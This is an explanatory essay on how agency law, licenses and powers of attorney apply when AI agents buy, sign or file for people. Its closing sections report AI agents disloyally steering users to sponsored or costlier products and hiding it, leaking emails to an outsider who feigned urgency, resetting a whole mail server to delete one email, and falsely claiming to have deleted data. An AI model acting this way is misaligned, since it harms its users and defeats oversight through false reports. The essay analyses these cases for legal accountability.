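# AI Agents Acting Under a Person's Legal Rights, Licenses and Authorizations

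## Rights, licenses and authority: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps and takes actions, such as placing an order or filing a form, with little or no human review of each one. Many of those actions have legal effect only because a person holds some right. The shopper can make contracts, the investor owns the shares, and the doctor has a medical license. The software has none of these, so the person using it is lending it, or trying to lend it, part of her legal position. People have had others buy, sell and sign for them for centuries, and a large body of law determines when those acts are legally effective. Judges and legislators made nearly all of that law with human intermediaries in mind.

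AI agents can now put groceries in an online cart and pay for them, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), so the question has become practical. Retailers decide whether to let these agents in, and their policies differ. Amazon blocks outside agents, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported. Evidence of consumer demand is mixed. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, took the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to buy things for them. But European research described in Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (2026) found that most consumers accept advice from AI but are not ready to give an agent control of their money. What people tell researchers may well differ from what they try on their phones. Even one agent using a saved card raises the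 legal problem, whatever most consumers want.

Chatbots have already caused many disputes, mostly over what users typed in and what the chatbots produced. A 2026 client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie distinguishes agents by their capacity to act. An agent can transact, enter computer systems and commit its user to a deal, which brings in the law of contract, agency, civil wrongs and computer access. The firm found few US statutes or decisions that explicitly mention AI agents, so courts have to rely largely on older legal ideas.

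### Liberties, powers and licenses

In ordinary speech, "right" can mean several things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four basic positions, and most legal philosophers still use his scheme. Two of the four concern what the holder of a right does herself.

One is a liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* are homely ones: picking up a shell on the beach, or painting one's own bedroom red. The other is a power, the ability to change a legal relation, whether one's own or someone else's. Before two people sign a lease nobody owes any rent, and afterwards somebody does. Selling, promising, making a will and giving consent are all uses of powers. (Hohfeld's remaining two positions concern other people's conduct. An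 employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay them, and a car owner has an immunity against a neighbor's selling the car, because the neighbor has no power to.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* distinguishes a liberty, which concerns what a person *may* do, from a power, which concerns what she *can* do. The two are easy to confuse because the same person usually has both, but it is possible to have one without the other. Under an old English rule known as market overt, someone who bought stolen goods in an open market could become their owner, so the thief had the power to sell them but not the liberty. A sixteen-year-old at a car showroom has the liberty to negotiate but, in most places, lacks the power to firmly bind herself to buy. The same distinction appears throughout the law on acting for others, where an employee who ignores his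 instructions can often commit his employer to a deal he was not allowed to make.

A license is a public permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, attributes nearly the same definition of a permit to the law professors Eric Biber and J.B. Ruhl. The term is broad in US law. Biber and Ruhl point out in *The Permit Power Revisited* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, counts approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and any "other form of permission" as licenses.

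In Hohfeld's terms, a license gives its holder a liberty, meaning that someone licensed to drive or perform surgery has no duty to refrain from doing so. Unlike the liberty to paint a bedroom, which everyone has by default, this liberty is an exception to a general ban. The state forbids everyone to perform surgery, then lifts the ban for named people who have shown they are fit to do it. A surgeon's license therefore does not cover whoever she sends in her place.

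### Acting through someone else

Private people have the power to appoint others to take legal steps for them. The law of agency governs this power and involves three roles. The principal is the person or organization for whom another acts. The legal agent acts for the principal. The third party is whoever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as a seller or a broker.

US lawyers commonly start from the definitions in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, and its Restatements are not binding law, though courts often adopt them. Under its definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows another, the legal agent, that she wants him to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and he agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent owes the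 principal loyalty. Both parties must be persons, and Kleinberger (2011), a law textbook, excluded machines and computer programs. Whether an AI system could ever qualify is a separate dispute.

An act of the legal agent can bind the principal by three main routes.

A legal agent has *actual authority* when, at the time he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done toward him that she wants him to act that way. For example, a manager has actual authority to order twenty kilos of coffee from the usual roaster if the café owner tells him to. The principal need not spell everything out. *Authority is the eye of the beholder* (Whatley, 2024) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who explained in his 1968 opinion in *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* that a board of directors that appoints a managing director thereby authorizes him to do whatever usually goes with the office.

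*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. The café owner has let her manager order from the roaster every month for a year, then privately tells him to stop. If he orders again and the roaster hasn't heard about the change, she must still pay. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) makes clear that both actual and apparent authority rest on a reasonable belief that the principal caused. The agent holds that belief in the case of actual authority, and the third party holds it in the case of apparent authority.

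In *ratification*, a principal affirms an act that another person has already done, which retroactively gives the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Suppose a waiter with no authority to buy anything orders an espresso machine in the café's name. If the owner, knowing the facts, tells the dealer that she will keep it and pay, she has ratified the order. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as a one-sided expression of assent by the principal. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, considers the doctrine useful in practice and somewhat untidy in theory. A principal cannot ratify the act of someone who neither was her agent nor purported to be. A federal appeals court applied this rule in a case about text message advertising, summarized in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, when it rejected a plaintiff's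 argument that five defendants had ratified an unlawful text sent by another company.

Lord Denning illustrated apparent authority with the example of a board that appoints a managing director and tells him not to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. His actual authority stops at £500, but his apparent authority includes everything a managing director can usually do. The company must therefore honor his larger orders when the seller does not know of the limit.

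The agent cannot create this kind of authority through its own statements. In a 2024 case that Whatley comments on, the English High Court decided a dispute over 80 million face masks. The manufacturer, Hitex, sued the buyer, Uniserve, for refusing to take and pay for most of them. Each company said that intermediaries had bound the other, but neither could prove actual authority. Uniserve relied on an email in which a man named Waller wrote that Hitex could make five million masks a week. Hitex had neither asked Waller to represent it nor known what he was promising, so his email did not bind it. But Uniserve had told its own intermediary to run the negotiations and had let him speak for it. The court held that he could bind Uniserve, and Hitex won.

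### Nobody can pass on more than they hold

A principal cannot give an agent more authority than she has. Lawyers apply the same idea to property, where a seller who does not own a bicycle has no title to pass on, and to public bodies. In *Leonard v. City of Canton* (Mississippi, 1858), the court quoted the familiar maxim that a derived power "can never be greater than the source from which it is derived". A man who already held a year's license from the local Board of Police had paid the city for a supposed privilege that it had no power to sell, and the court held that he could recover the money.

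Under the Restatement, the same limit applies to agency. An individual can act as a principal only if she would have the capacity to do the act herself. The sixteen-year-old in the showroom would still lack capacity if she sent her adult brother to sign in her name.

Apparent authority is consistent with the maxim, which limits an agent to what the principal could legally do. The managing director with the £500 limit exceeds his instructions when he binds his company to an order for £5,000, but the company itself could always have placed that order. Market overt was a true exception because the buyer got a title that the thief never had. Lawmakers have created similar exceptions to protect innocent buyers.

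The maxim also applies when an agent wants to hand the work to someone else. Under the Restatement, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* lists the only four cases in which California lets an agent delegate: the act is "purely mechanical", the agent cannot lawfully do it but the subagent can, local custom permits the delegation, or the principal has specially authorized it. The principal can forbid delegation even in these cases.

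Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* applies the maxim to software. It is an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops technical standards, and it has no legal force. Bucci and Lu argue that an automated system generates no authority of its own and can exercise only the authority that a principal holds and has granted, which is usually much less than all she holds. They also separate authority from capability. A human assistant with the keys to a whole building generally understands that he has permission to enter one room, but a program with a working password will act to the full extent of the access it gives, unless someone has built in a narrower limit. The password itself seldom records why its owner shared it.

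### Three questions

Whether a person can use a right through someone else is really three questions, and they arise for a purchase as much as for a medical license or a gun:

1. Can anyone exercise this right through another at all?
2. If so, does the other's act count as the principal's own?
3. Who answers for it when something goes wrong?

The law permits delegation by default. The California rule, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets an agent do anything the principal might do, except acts to which the principal "is bound to give his personal attention". A neighboring section, in Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009), extends this to every act under the code "unless a contrary intention clearly appears". Under the Restatement, if an act falls within the exception, an agent's performance of it does not count as performance by the principal.

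Counting as the principal's own act is what lawyers call attribution. For contracts it runs through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

"Answering" is the loosest of these words. It can mean paying a contract price, compensating someone who got hurt, losing a license or going to prison, and more than one person may have to answer. Under the California provisions that Justia reproduces, a principal answers to outsiders for her agent's negligence in the business she gave him, and for wrongful acts he commits in and as part of that business. She answers for his other wrongs only if she authorized or ratified them. Under the sections in Justia's *2007 California Civil Code Article 4. Obligations Of Agents To Third Persons* (2007), anyone who claims to act for another warrants that he has the authority he claims, and an agent answers personally for acts that are wrongful in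 themselves. The agent also owes his principal a duty to stay within his actual authority, so the managing director who binds the company to £5,000 of goods may have to explain the purchase to the board.

One ordinary errand can produce a different answer to each question. Suppose a florist with a driver's license sends an employee who has none to the wholesale market in her van to buy roses on the shop's account. He buys the roses and carelessly hits a parked car on the way back. The florist could buy roses through him, so the purchase is hers and she owes the wholesaler. But she could not drive through him, because her license gave a liberty only to her and she had no power to lend it. He was therefore driving unlawfully, whatever she told him. The owner of the parked car can recover from him and also from her, because an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course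 of their work. The penalty for unlicensed driving falls on him, though in some states she may also face a penalty for letting him take the van.

### A physician's four errands

Suppose a physician sends her AI agent one message asking it to buy an office printer for at most $200, sell some shares, renew a patient's blood-pressure prescription and take delivery of a rifle. The agent has her card number, her brokerage login and access to the software she uses to write prescriptions. She is an adult, owns the shares, has a medical license in good standing and may lawfully own the rifle, so she could do all four things herself.

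To buy the printer, she needs only the power to contract, which almost every adult has, and the seller hardly cares who she is as long as the card works. Her $200 cap resembles the £500 limit in Lord Denning's example. The seller sees only an order and a card number, not the cap, so if the agent orders a $260 model, someone has to pay the extra $60 or return the printer.

Selling the shares also exercises a power, this time over property she already owns. But she can access the shares only through an account at a broker, and the broker has rules about who may log in and place orders, so the agent may need the broker's permission as well as hers.

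The prescription involves both a license and a power. The license gives the physician the liberty to prescribe. The power lets her change someone else's legal position, because her prescription permits the pharmacist to dispense a drug he would otherwise have to withhold. A mistake in the prescription affects the patient, who took no part in the arrangement between the physician and her software.

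For the rifle, she relies on a liberty to possess a weapon. US law withholds that liberty from some people, so whoever hands over the rifle has a reason to care who receives it. Since a program can't physically take the rifle, "take delivery" must mean that it completes a form, opens a lock or sends someone.

She sent all four instructions in the same message, and the agent's technical access doesn't exactly match any of them. The agent could use her card to buy a printer at several times the price she set. With her login for the prescribing software, it can open the records of every patient she treats, though she mentioned only one.

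## Legal acts a person may and may not do through another

The physician could authorize a human assistant to buy her printer without signing anything. She could simply tell him to, or have a settled habit of sending him. People can delegate most buying, selling and paying this way, along with routine filings such as renewing a parking permit. If the assistant buys the wrong printer, money can usually fix the mistake. The law requires more formality as the stakes rise. In California, for instance, an agent can sign a contract to sell a house only if the owner authorized him in writing.

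A person doesn't have to buy a printer personally, so the nature of the act doesn't prevent her from using software to do it. Statutes on electronic contracting determine whether the resulting contract binds her. Some other acts, such as voting in a US election, are ones nobody can do for her, no matter what she signs. Between these extremes are many acts that she can do through someone else only by following a set form, usually a power of attorney.

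### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a record in which a principal authorizes someone to act in her place. The rules vary by state, but many states have adopted some version of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for state legislatures to enact. An analysis of the Michigan Legislature's *House Bills 4644 through 4646* counted 30 other states with a similar process. The Act covers property and finances, while other statutes cover health-care decisions and shareholders' voting proxies.

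Under the Act, an agent appointed to manage someone's money must be a "person". The definition includes individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and government bodies, and ends with "any other legal or commercial entity". Software is not listed, so a program would qualify only if it counted as a legal entity under that last phrase. The company that runs an AI agent is a person, though, so someone could appoint the company if it agreed to serve. Florida does not allow this, because the agent there must be an adult human being or a financial institution with trust powers and a place of business in the state, according to Public.Law's *Qualifications of agent; execution of power of attorney*.

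Next, the principal decides what his agent may do. If he writes that she can do everything he could do, the Act gives her general authority over his real estate, bank accounts, shares, insurance, lawsuits and taxes, among other things. That wording would give her no authority in Florida, where the statute requires the principal to identify each specific authority.

Even under the Act, some powers need an express grant. The daughter cannot do any of these on general wording alone:

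- make gifts
- create, change or revoke a living trust
- change who inherits a joint account or who benefits from a policy or pension
- waive his right to a survivor's annuity
- pass her authority on to somebody else
- exercise powers he holds as a fiduciary for others

The drafters restricted these acts because they can use up the principal's property or upset his plans for it after his death. A uniform act of 1988 let an agent with general authority over insurance name a policy's beneficiary, but the 2006 Act removed that power from the general grant. Florida goes further and requires the principal to sign or initial beside most of the powers on this list.

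The principal then signs the power of attorney. If he can't hold a pen, he may direct someone else to sign his name, but only in his "conscious presence", which usually means within sight or hearing. An electronic signature is valid if he makes it with "present intent to authenticate or adopt a record". The Act does not require a notary, but a signature acknowledged before one is presumed genuine. Acknowledgment also helps with banks, which often hesitate to accept these documents. A bank that receives an acknowledged power has seven business days to accept it or to ask for a certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. If the bank refuses without a recognized excuse, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal fees. States can choose to limit this duty to powers on the official form. An AI agent that logs in with a customer's password presents no power of attorney,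 so the bank has no duty under the Act to deal with it.

The daughter becomes his agent when she accepts the role, which she can do by starting to act. From then on she must follow his reasonable expectations as far as she knows them, and otherwise act in his best interest. She must also act in good faith and stay within her authority. He cannot waive these duties, but he can loosen others, such as keeping records. The comments to the Act quote the law professor Karen Boxx's view that the duties should bind only someone who "knows of the role, is able to accept responsibility, and affirmatively accepts". A program can start paying bills without meeting any of these conditions.

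### Privacy requests and tax matters

Some statutes create a representative for a single purpose. Californians can tell a business to disclose, correct or delete the data it holds on them, or to stop selling it. The state privacy agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (CPPA, 2026) let an "authorized agent" make these requests for them. The agent must be a natural person or a business entity. For a request to disclose, correct or delete, the business may ask for proof of the consumer's signed permission. It may also have her confirm that permission or verify her identity, but it can't require a full power of attorney.

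A company that runs an AI agent could therefore be the authorized agent, with the software as its tool. The company would have to keep the consumer's information secure and use it only for her requests, verification and fraud prevention. The regulations have no category for a consumer's own software that writes from her email account, and the business would probably treat the message as coming from her.

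A consumer does not need an agent to stop the sale of her data. Her browser can automatically send an opt-out signal, which a business that sells data must honor without checking who she is. The rules are much stricter if she wants copies of specific data and has no password-protected account. The business must then verify her identity "to a reasonably high degree of certainty", for example by matching three pieces of information and obtaining a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that the requester is the consumer. The difference makes sense because a false access request could give a stalker someone's file, while a false opt-out costs a company some advertising revenue.

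The volume of such requests will probably grow. California's Delete Act (text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack) requires a state website to let authorized agents help with deletion requests. Since August 1, 2026, data brokers have had to check that site at least every 45 days. A trade group for data brokers has complained that agents' requests often fail to identify the consumer or show that she authorized them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Prefer California Opt-Out Guidance Instead of Rules*. The brokers have an interest in slowing deletions down, but the complaint is plausible, and software could make the problem more common. CalPrivacy asked for comments on making privacy rights easier to use, and the comment period closed on April 6, 2026, according to its *Reducing friction in the exercise of privacy rights*. *Delegating to Machines* (Mathews, Radke and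 colleagues, 2026), a set of slides by privacy lawyers, treats whether AI agents may file requests in bulk as an open question.

Tax law is narrower. Under the Internal Revenue Service's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021), a taxpayer's representative before the IRS must be an individual who is eligible to practice there. The IRS's *Publication 947* lists attorneys, certified public accountants and enrolled agents among those eligible. The representative can negotiate and sign agreements, but can't bring in a substitute unless the form expressly allows it, and can never cash the taxpayer's refund check. A different form lets an individual or an organization look at her tax records without representing her, so a software company could in principle use it. The taxpayer still owes the tax, no matter who represents her.

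Taxpayers must usually sign their own tax returns. The IRS lets a representative sign "only in limited situations", chiefly when illness, injury or a long stay abroad prevents the taxpayer from signing.

### Acts that nobody else can do

The Florida statute bars an agent from certain acts, however broadly the power of attorney is worded. The agent may not vote in a public election for the principal, make or revoke the principal's will, or swear to what the principal personally knows. The agent also may not use powers the principal holds as a trustee, or perform a contract that calls for the principal's own services, such as painting a commissioned portrait.

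It is hard to prove what a testator wanted because she is dead by the time anyone disputes her will. Legislatures therefore require a short formal procedure, normally with two witnesses. The form in Alper Law's *Self-Proving Affidavit for a Florida Will* has the witnesses swear that the testator declared the document to be her will and signed it in front of them. The rule is oddly narrow, however, because an agent with an express grant can change the beneficiary of a large life insurance policy, but no grant would let him change who receives a watch under a will.

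Voting is also personal, because each citizen is supposed to cast one vote using her own judgment, and a transferable vote would be easy to buy or extort. Federal law does let a voter who is blind, disabled or unable to read choose someone to help her, other than her employer or union.

An oath works by exposing the speaker to punishment. Most US federal proceedings accept a signed statement "under penalty of perjury" in place of a sworn one, and a person who willfully lies in either can go to prison. A legal agent can swear an oath, but only to what he knows himself. Florida banks, for example, may ask an agent for an affidavit that, to the best of his knowledge after a diligent search, the principal is alive and has not revoked the power of attorney. The agent signs it in his own name and bears the risk of punishment himself. A program can't go to prison, so its oath would add nothing to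 its statement.

A witness of fact in a US federal court must have personal knowledge and promise to tell the truth. On cross-examination, the other side's lawyer can test her memory and honesty with questions she has not seen. Organizations are a partial exception because they have no memory of their own, so in a pretrial deposition a company chooses people to speak for it, and they must learn what the company knows.

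All these rules have good reasons behind them, but the reasons don't determine exactly which acts a person may do through another. Most places require both partners to attend their own wedding, so that someone can see that each consents. California lets a service member deployed in a war or conflict marry through a person who holds a power of attorney. Montana lets both partners send stand-ins if one of them lives in the state or is on active military duty. Free consent is just as important in Montana, but the legislature accepted other proof of it. The United Kingdom allows proxy voting in public elections, and an English court can make a will for an adult who lacks the capacity to make one. A legislature could likewise let people do more or fewer legal acts through AI agents.

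### What a click proves

An AI agent may prepare everything and leave the person only a button to press. Bucci and Lu distinguish systems that recommend, which exercise no authority, from those that execute. By that test the person acts when she presses the button, and she complies with many of the rules that require her to act personally. They also describe arrangements in which software prepares and filters decisions, and so shapes the outcome without formally deciding it. Whether such an arrangement still serves a rule's purpose depends on the rule.

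Voting is the easiest case. Under election law, a voter has never had to show how she made up her mind, and she may copy a party's list of candidates name by name. If she copies an AI system's list instead and marks the ballot herself, the safeguards against bought and coerced votes work just as well.

A click alone usually does not make a valid will, because no one has witnessed it. Florida, for example, accepts electronic wills but still requires witnesses. If the person also signs before witnesses, there is decent evidence that she wanted the document to be her will, but much less that she understood it. This was also true of wills drafted by lawyers, but a lawyer can testify later about what the client asked for. An AI system leaves at best a log of the conversation, which might be better evidence than a lawyer's memory, though the provider might have deleted it.

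Rules that rely on punishment are weakened most when a person can approve software's work with a click, without reading it. A taxpayer signs her return under penalties of perjury, but she commits the crime only if she willfully states something she does not believe to be true. If she never read line 14, she may have no belief about it. Prosecutors can sometimes win by showing that she deliberately avoided learning the truth, but that is hard to prove if she was merely in a hurry. She will still owe any missing tax with interest, and perhaps a civil penalty, but the threat of prison gives her little reason to check what the software wrote.

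California's privacy regulations contain a useful standard for real human review, although the CPPA wrote it for businesses that make decisions about consumers. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A taxpayer who checks the draft return against her own records would meet this standard. Mathews and colleagues warn that too many approval steps lead users to approve everything unread, which would not meet it. Their slides also recommend confirmation steps as legal evidence, but a record of clicks shows only that a person had the chance to stop the agent and is poor evidence that she thought about the decision.

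Mathews and colleagues also ask whether some acts should always require a human, and list contract formation, waivers of legal rights, arbitration clauses and consent to the use of sensitive data. Most of these requirements would be new. Forming a contract is one of the acts people can delegate most freely, and requiring a human for every contract would end automated purchasing. The case for requiring a human is stronger for waivers and sensitive data, where a person can lose something she didn't know was at stake.

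### Trustees and directors

Trustees and company directors already act for others, so delegating their work also raises the maxim about derived power. Under the NCCUSL Act, an agent can exercise a principal's fiduciary powers only if the principal expressly grants them and is free to delegate them.

Courts once required trustees to make discretionary decisions themselves, including investment decisions. That rule worked better for a trust that held a family farm than for one that held a portfolio of shares. Under the more recent Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted, a trustee may delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skill would. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the delegate and setting the terms, and must periodically review the delegate's work. A trustee who does all this is not liable to the beneficiaries for the delegate's mistakes. The delegate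 also owes the trust a duty of care, so the beneficiaries can sue the delegate instead.

The power of attorney Act contains a similar protection. The widower's daughter is not liable for the errors of a "person" she engages, such as an accountant, if she selects and monitors that person with care. Software is not a person under the Act. Read literally, the protection would not apply if she let an AI agent pay her father's bills. A court would judge the software's mistakes as part of her own performance, and she would have to show that she used it as carefully as agents in her position ordinarily do. Her liability for the same program could therefore depend on whether she licensed it or hired the company that runs it. If she hired an investment firm whose software picks the shares, for example, the protection would apply because the firm is a person under the Act.

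Company directors have more room to delegate, because no board could run a large business by itself. In Delaware, where many big US companies are incorporated, the board can leave daily management to officers and pass many decisions to committees of directors, though a committee can't change the bylaws or recommend a merger to the shareholders. Each director must be a natural person and can't vote by proxy at board meetings. Shareholders routinely vote by proxy because they are dealing with their own property, whereas a director owes her judgment to other people.

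Delaware's corporate statute lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A forecast that an AI system wrote and the finance chief presented would probably count as an officer's report, while one that went straight from the software to the board fits the statute less well. Delegation doesn't end the board's duty to oversee the company. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. A board could let software approve supplier payments up to $50,000, but it would need a way to find out if payments were going to the wrong people.

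## Whether an AI system can be an agent in law

When a human assistant overspends, the law of agency determines whether the employer must pay the seller and whether the employer can recover the money from the assistant. An AI agent can also overspend, but lawyers who write about the subject mostly agree that an AI system isn't a legal agent today. They disagree about whether that should change and which rules should apply in the meantime.

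### The argument from the Restatement

The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons who both assent to it. The argument that software can't be a legal agent is that it meets none of these requirements, because it can't assent, isn't a person and can't owe duties.

The Restatement's official commentary also deals with software directly, and Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* sets out the relevant passages. A person is a human being, an organization, a government body or any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. A computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. The commentary classes programs with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The notes cite a court that treated a dog as a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute. They also cite a law review article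 by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, can't be a party to a lawsuit and has no interests of its own.

Assent is the easiest requirement to dispute, because courts judge it by outward signs. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that an agency relationship exists if a reasonable person would conclude that it does. An AI agent that replies "I'll order it now" and then orders it gives the same signs as a willing human assistant. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, answer that software can't have a consensual relationship with anyone, since people just build it and launch it. This answer seems right, but it depends on the requirement that an agent be a person. A human assistant who agrees to a task takes on obligations that a court can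 enforce against him, while the same words from a program create no obligations for anyone, except possibly the company that runs it.

Personhood is a legal classification that legislatures can change, and corporations are persons because the law made them so. The commentary describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present", which Powell reads as allowing for future change. Legal personhood has also not always been necessary to bind a principal. Roman law denied slaves legal personality, but their contracts could bind their masters.

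Modern law requires little of an agent beyond being a person. Under the American Law Institute's rules, almost any person can act for another, and a lack of capacity affects only the extent of the agent's own duties and liabilities. A sixteen-year-old who couldn't firmly bind herself to buy a car could therefore buy one as her adult brother's agent.

The fiduciary requirement concerns whether an agent owes loyalty, rather than whether it acts loyally. A bookkeeper who steals from his employer is still her agent, and the theft is a breach because he owed her loyalty. Evidence that software acts disloyally therefore shows that it would make a bad agent, not that it can't be one. Researchers at New York University are studying how AI systems can comply with fiduciary duties, according to the NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Agency Law*. But acting dutifully isn't enough to make software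 an agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an early paper in a line of work by the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong, the computer scientist Jiaxin Pei and others, points out that programming software to act dutifully doesn't give it a legal duty, so its user has no claim against it if it stops acting that way.

The Restatement's argument therefore succeeds under present law, mainly because of personhood. It doesn't settle who is bound by what the software does.

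### The AI agent as a tool

One answer is that AI agents are literally "instrumentalities", or tools, of the people who use them. An order placed through an AI agent is then the user's order, just as a letter typed on a word processor is the writer's letter. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) groups AI agents with browser extensions and password managers, as software that performs tasks for its user. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over access to Amazon's website.

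This view has the advantage of simplicity. The person who chose the software and benefits from it also bears the consequences, so she can't shift liability to a program that has no money. A seller can accept her order without investigating how she produced it. When the agent buys what she asked for, as it ordinarily does, no other theory would give a better result.

The tool analogy is less convincing when an AI agent does something its user never wanted. A hammer goes where its user swings it, but an AI agent is given a goal and chooses how to pursue it, influenced by training and hidden instructions that the user can't inspect. Calling the agent a tool also doesn't settle whose tool it is. Wu accepts this, and argues that the provider can hold delegated authority and exceed it, even though the code can't. A provider that uses a customer's session for its own projects is no longer acting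 on the customer's behalf.

Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, also argue that the company operating a shopping bot might be a legal agent, though the bot itself is not. A disappointed customer could make this argument in court to seek payment from the company. The court would look at how she set up the bot and what terms she accepted. Some providers already declare an agency relationship in their terms, while others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding. Stern and Greenwood also see a business opportunity for outside companies to serve as the customer's legal agent, much as some payment companies take on liability for goods that others sell.

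### Agency law by analogy

Courts could also borrow from agency law without calling the software a legal agent. Ayres and Balkin favor this because many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. If software has no intentions, a company might escape such a rule by giving an employee's job to a program. They propose that courts treat AI programs as "risky agents" and presume that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and companies behind the programs would have to meet objective standards of care.

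Ayres and Balkin's main principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. If an AI agent makes a contract for someone, that person can't object that they didn't know what it was doing. A company that uses AI for fiduciary work, such as managing a client's money, owes the same high standard of care as a human fiduciary. People can also be liable for training or supervising a program carelessly, or for offering others a program that foreseeably causes harm.

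One argument for the objective standard is that the law often considers a person's actual state of mind to protect human freedom, and software has no freedom to protect. For example, a newspaper is liable for defaming a public figure only if it knew the story was false or was reckless about it, because a stricter rule would deter people from saying useful things. Software doesn't censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply to it.

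Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, dislike describing programs as intending things because they think it leads readers to credit software with human abilities. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering methods to do both. A human agent stays within his instructions partly because he might have to pay if he doesn't. That risk doesn't deter software, but software can buy only through a seller's systems, which can refuse an order. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, similarly uses agency law and the economics of principal–agent problems to identify what might go wrong.

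Agency law also addresses disloyalty by agents, a problem that engineers had mostly overlooked. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction exactly, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai want developers to train these systems to be loyal. This would be useful, but an overcharged user would still need someone to sue to obtain a legal remedy.

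### What software lacks

Cheong, Hua and colleagues think in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy misleads people. A user who hears "agent" may expect loyalty, honest reports and competent work, but they argue that present systems can't reliably provide any of these.

The evidence on loyalty includes a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also turn an agent against its user. In one incident, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. Unlike a bribed human, who knows whom he is betraying, an AI agent receives its user's instructions and a stranger's message in the same stream of text and cannot reliably verify who wrote which.

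For the duty of care, a court asks what a reasonable agent in the same line of work would have done. For brokers and surgeons, that standard developed over decades through licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers, but nobody has developed one for AI agents. Tests that rank models don't establish what counts as careless. Cheong and colleagues also cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, a kind of error that a competent human assistant would not make.

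The two camps disagree most directly about disclosure. Desai and Riedl think that developers can make software report to its user and leave it little ability to do otherwise, whereas a human can withhold information. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names when they were still in its working context. They also cite a study in which the computing a model used on the same coding task varied by up to thirtyfold between runs, and models' advance estimates of their own use were too low. Each side is probably right about a different kind of disclosure. An ordinary log can record that an order went out at 3:04 p.m. for $900, but the agent's explanation of why it chose that printer is much less trustworthy.

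Failures like these may not last, since the systems are improving quickly, but the argument about accountability will probably last longer. Human agents obey partly because they could lose money, work or their freedom, and software can't lose any of these. Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts can simply extend to providers the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. Ayres and Balkin answer much of this well. If software can't meet a human agent's standard, that is a reason to apply the standard to the people who deploy it, who can suffer these losses.

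### The provider as a hidden principal

Agency law assumes that the agent takes direction from the principal. An AI agent also takes direction from the company that trained it, the company that hosts it and the developer who wrote its standing instructions, which may be three different businesses. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on what the agent does for its user. Lee argues that agency law can't yet deal with them properly, but proposes adapting it rather than abandoning it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also count platforms and advertisers as shadow principals.

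The idea of a shadow principal explains the $450 purchase better than the tool view does, because the agent worked well, but for somebody else. Agency law has long had rules for agents with more than one principal. Under the Restatement, such an agent may act for them in the same deal but must tell each about the other, disclose the facts that would affect their judgment, and deal fairly with both. A shadow principal is a problem because nobody makes these disclosures.

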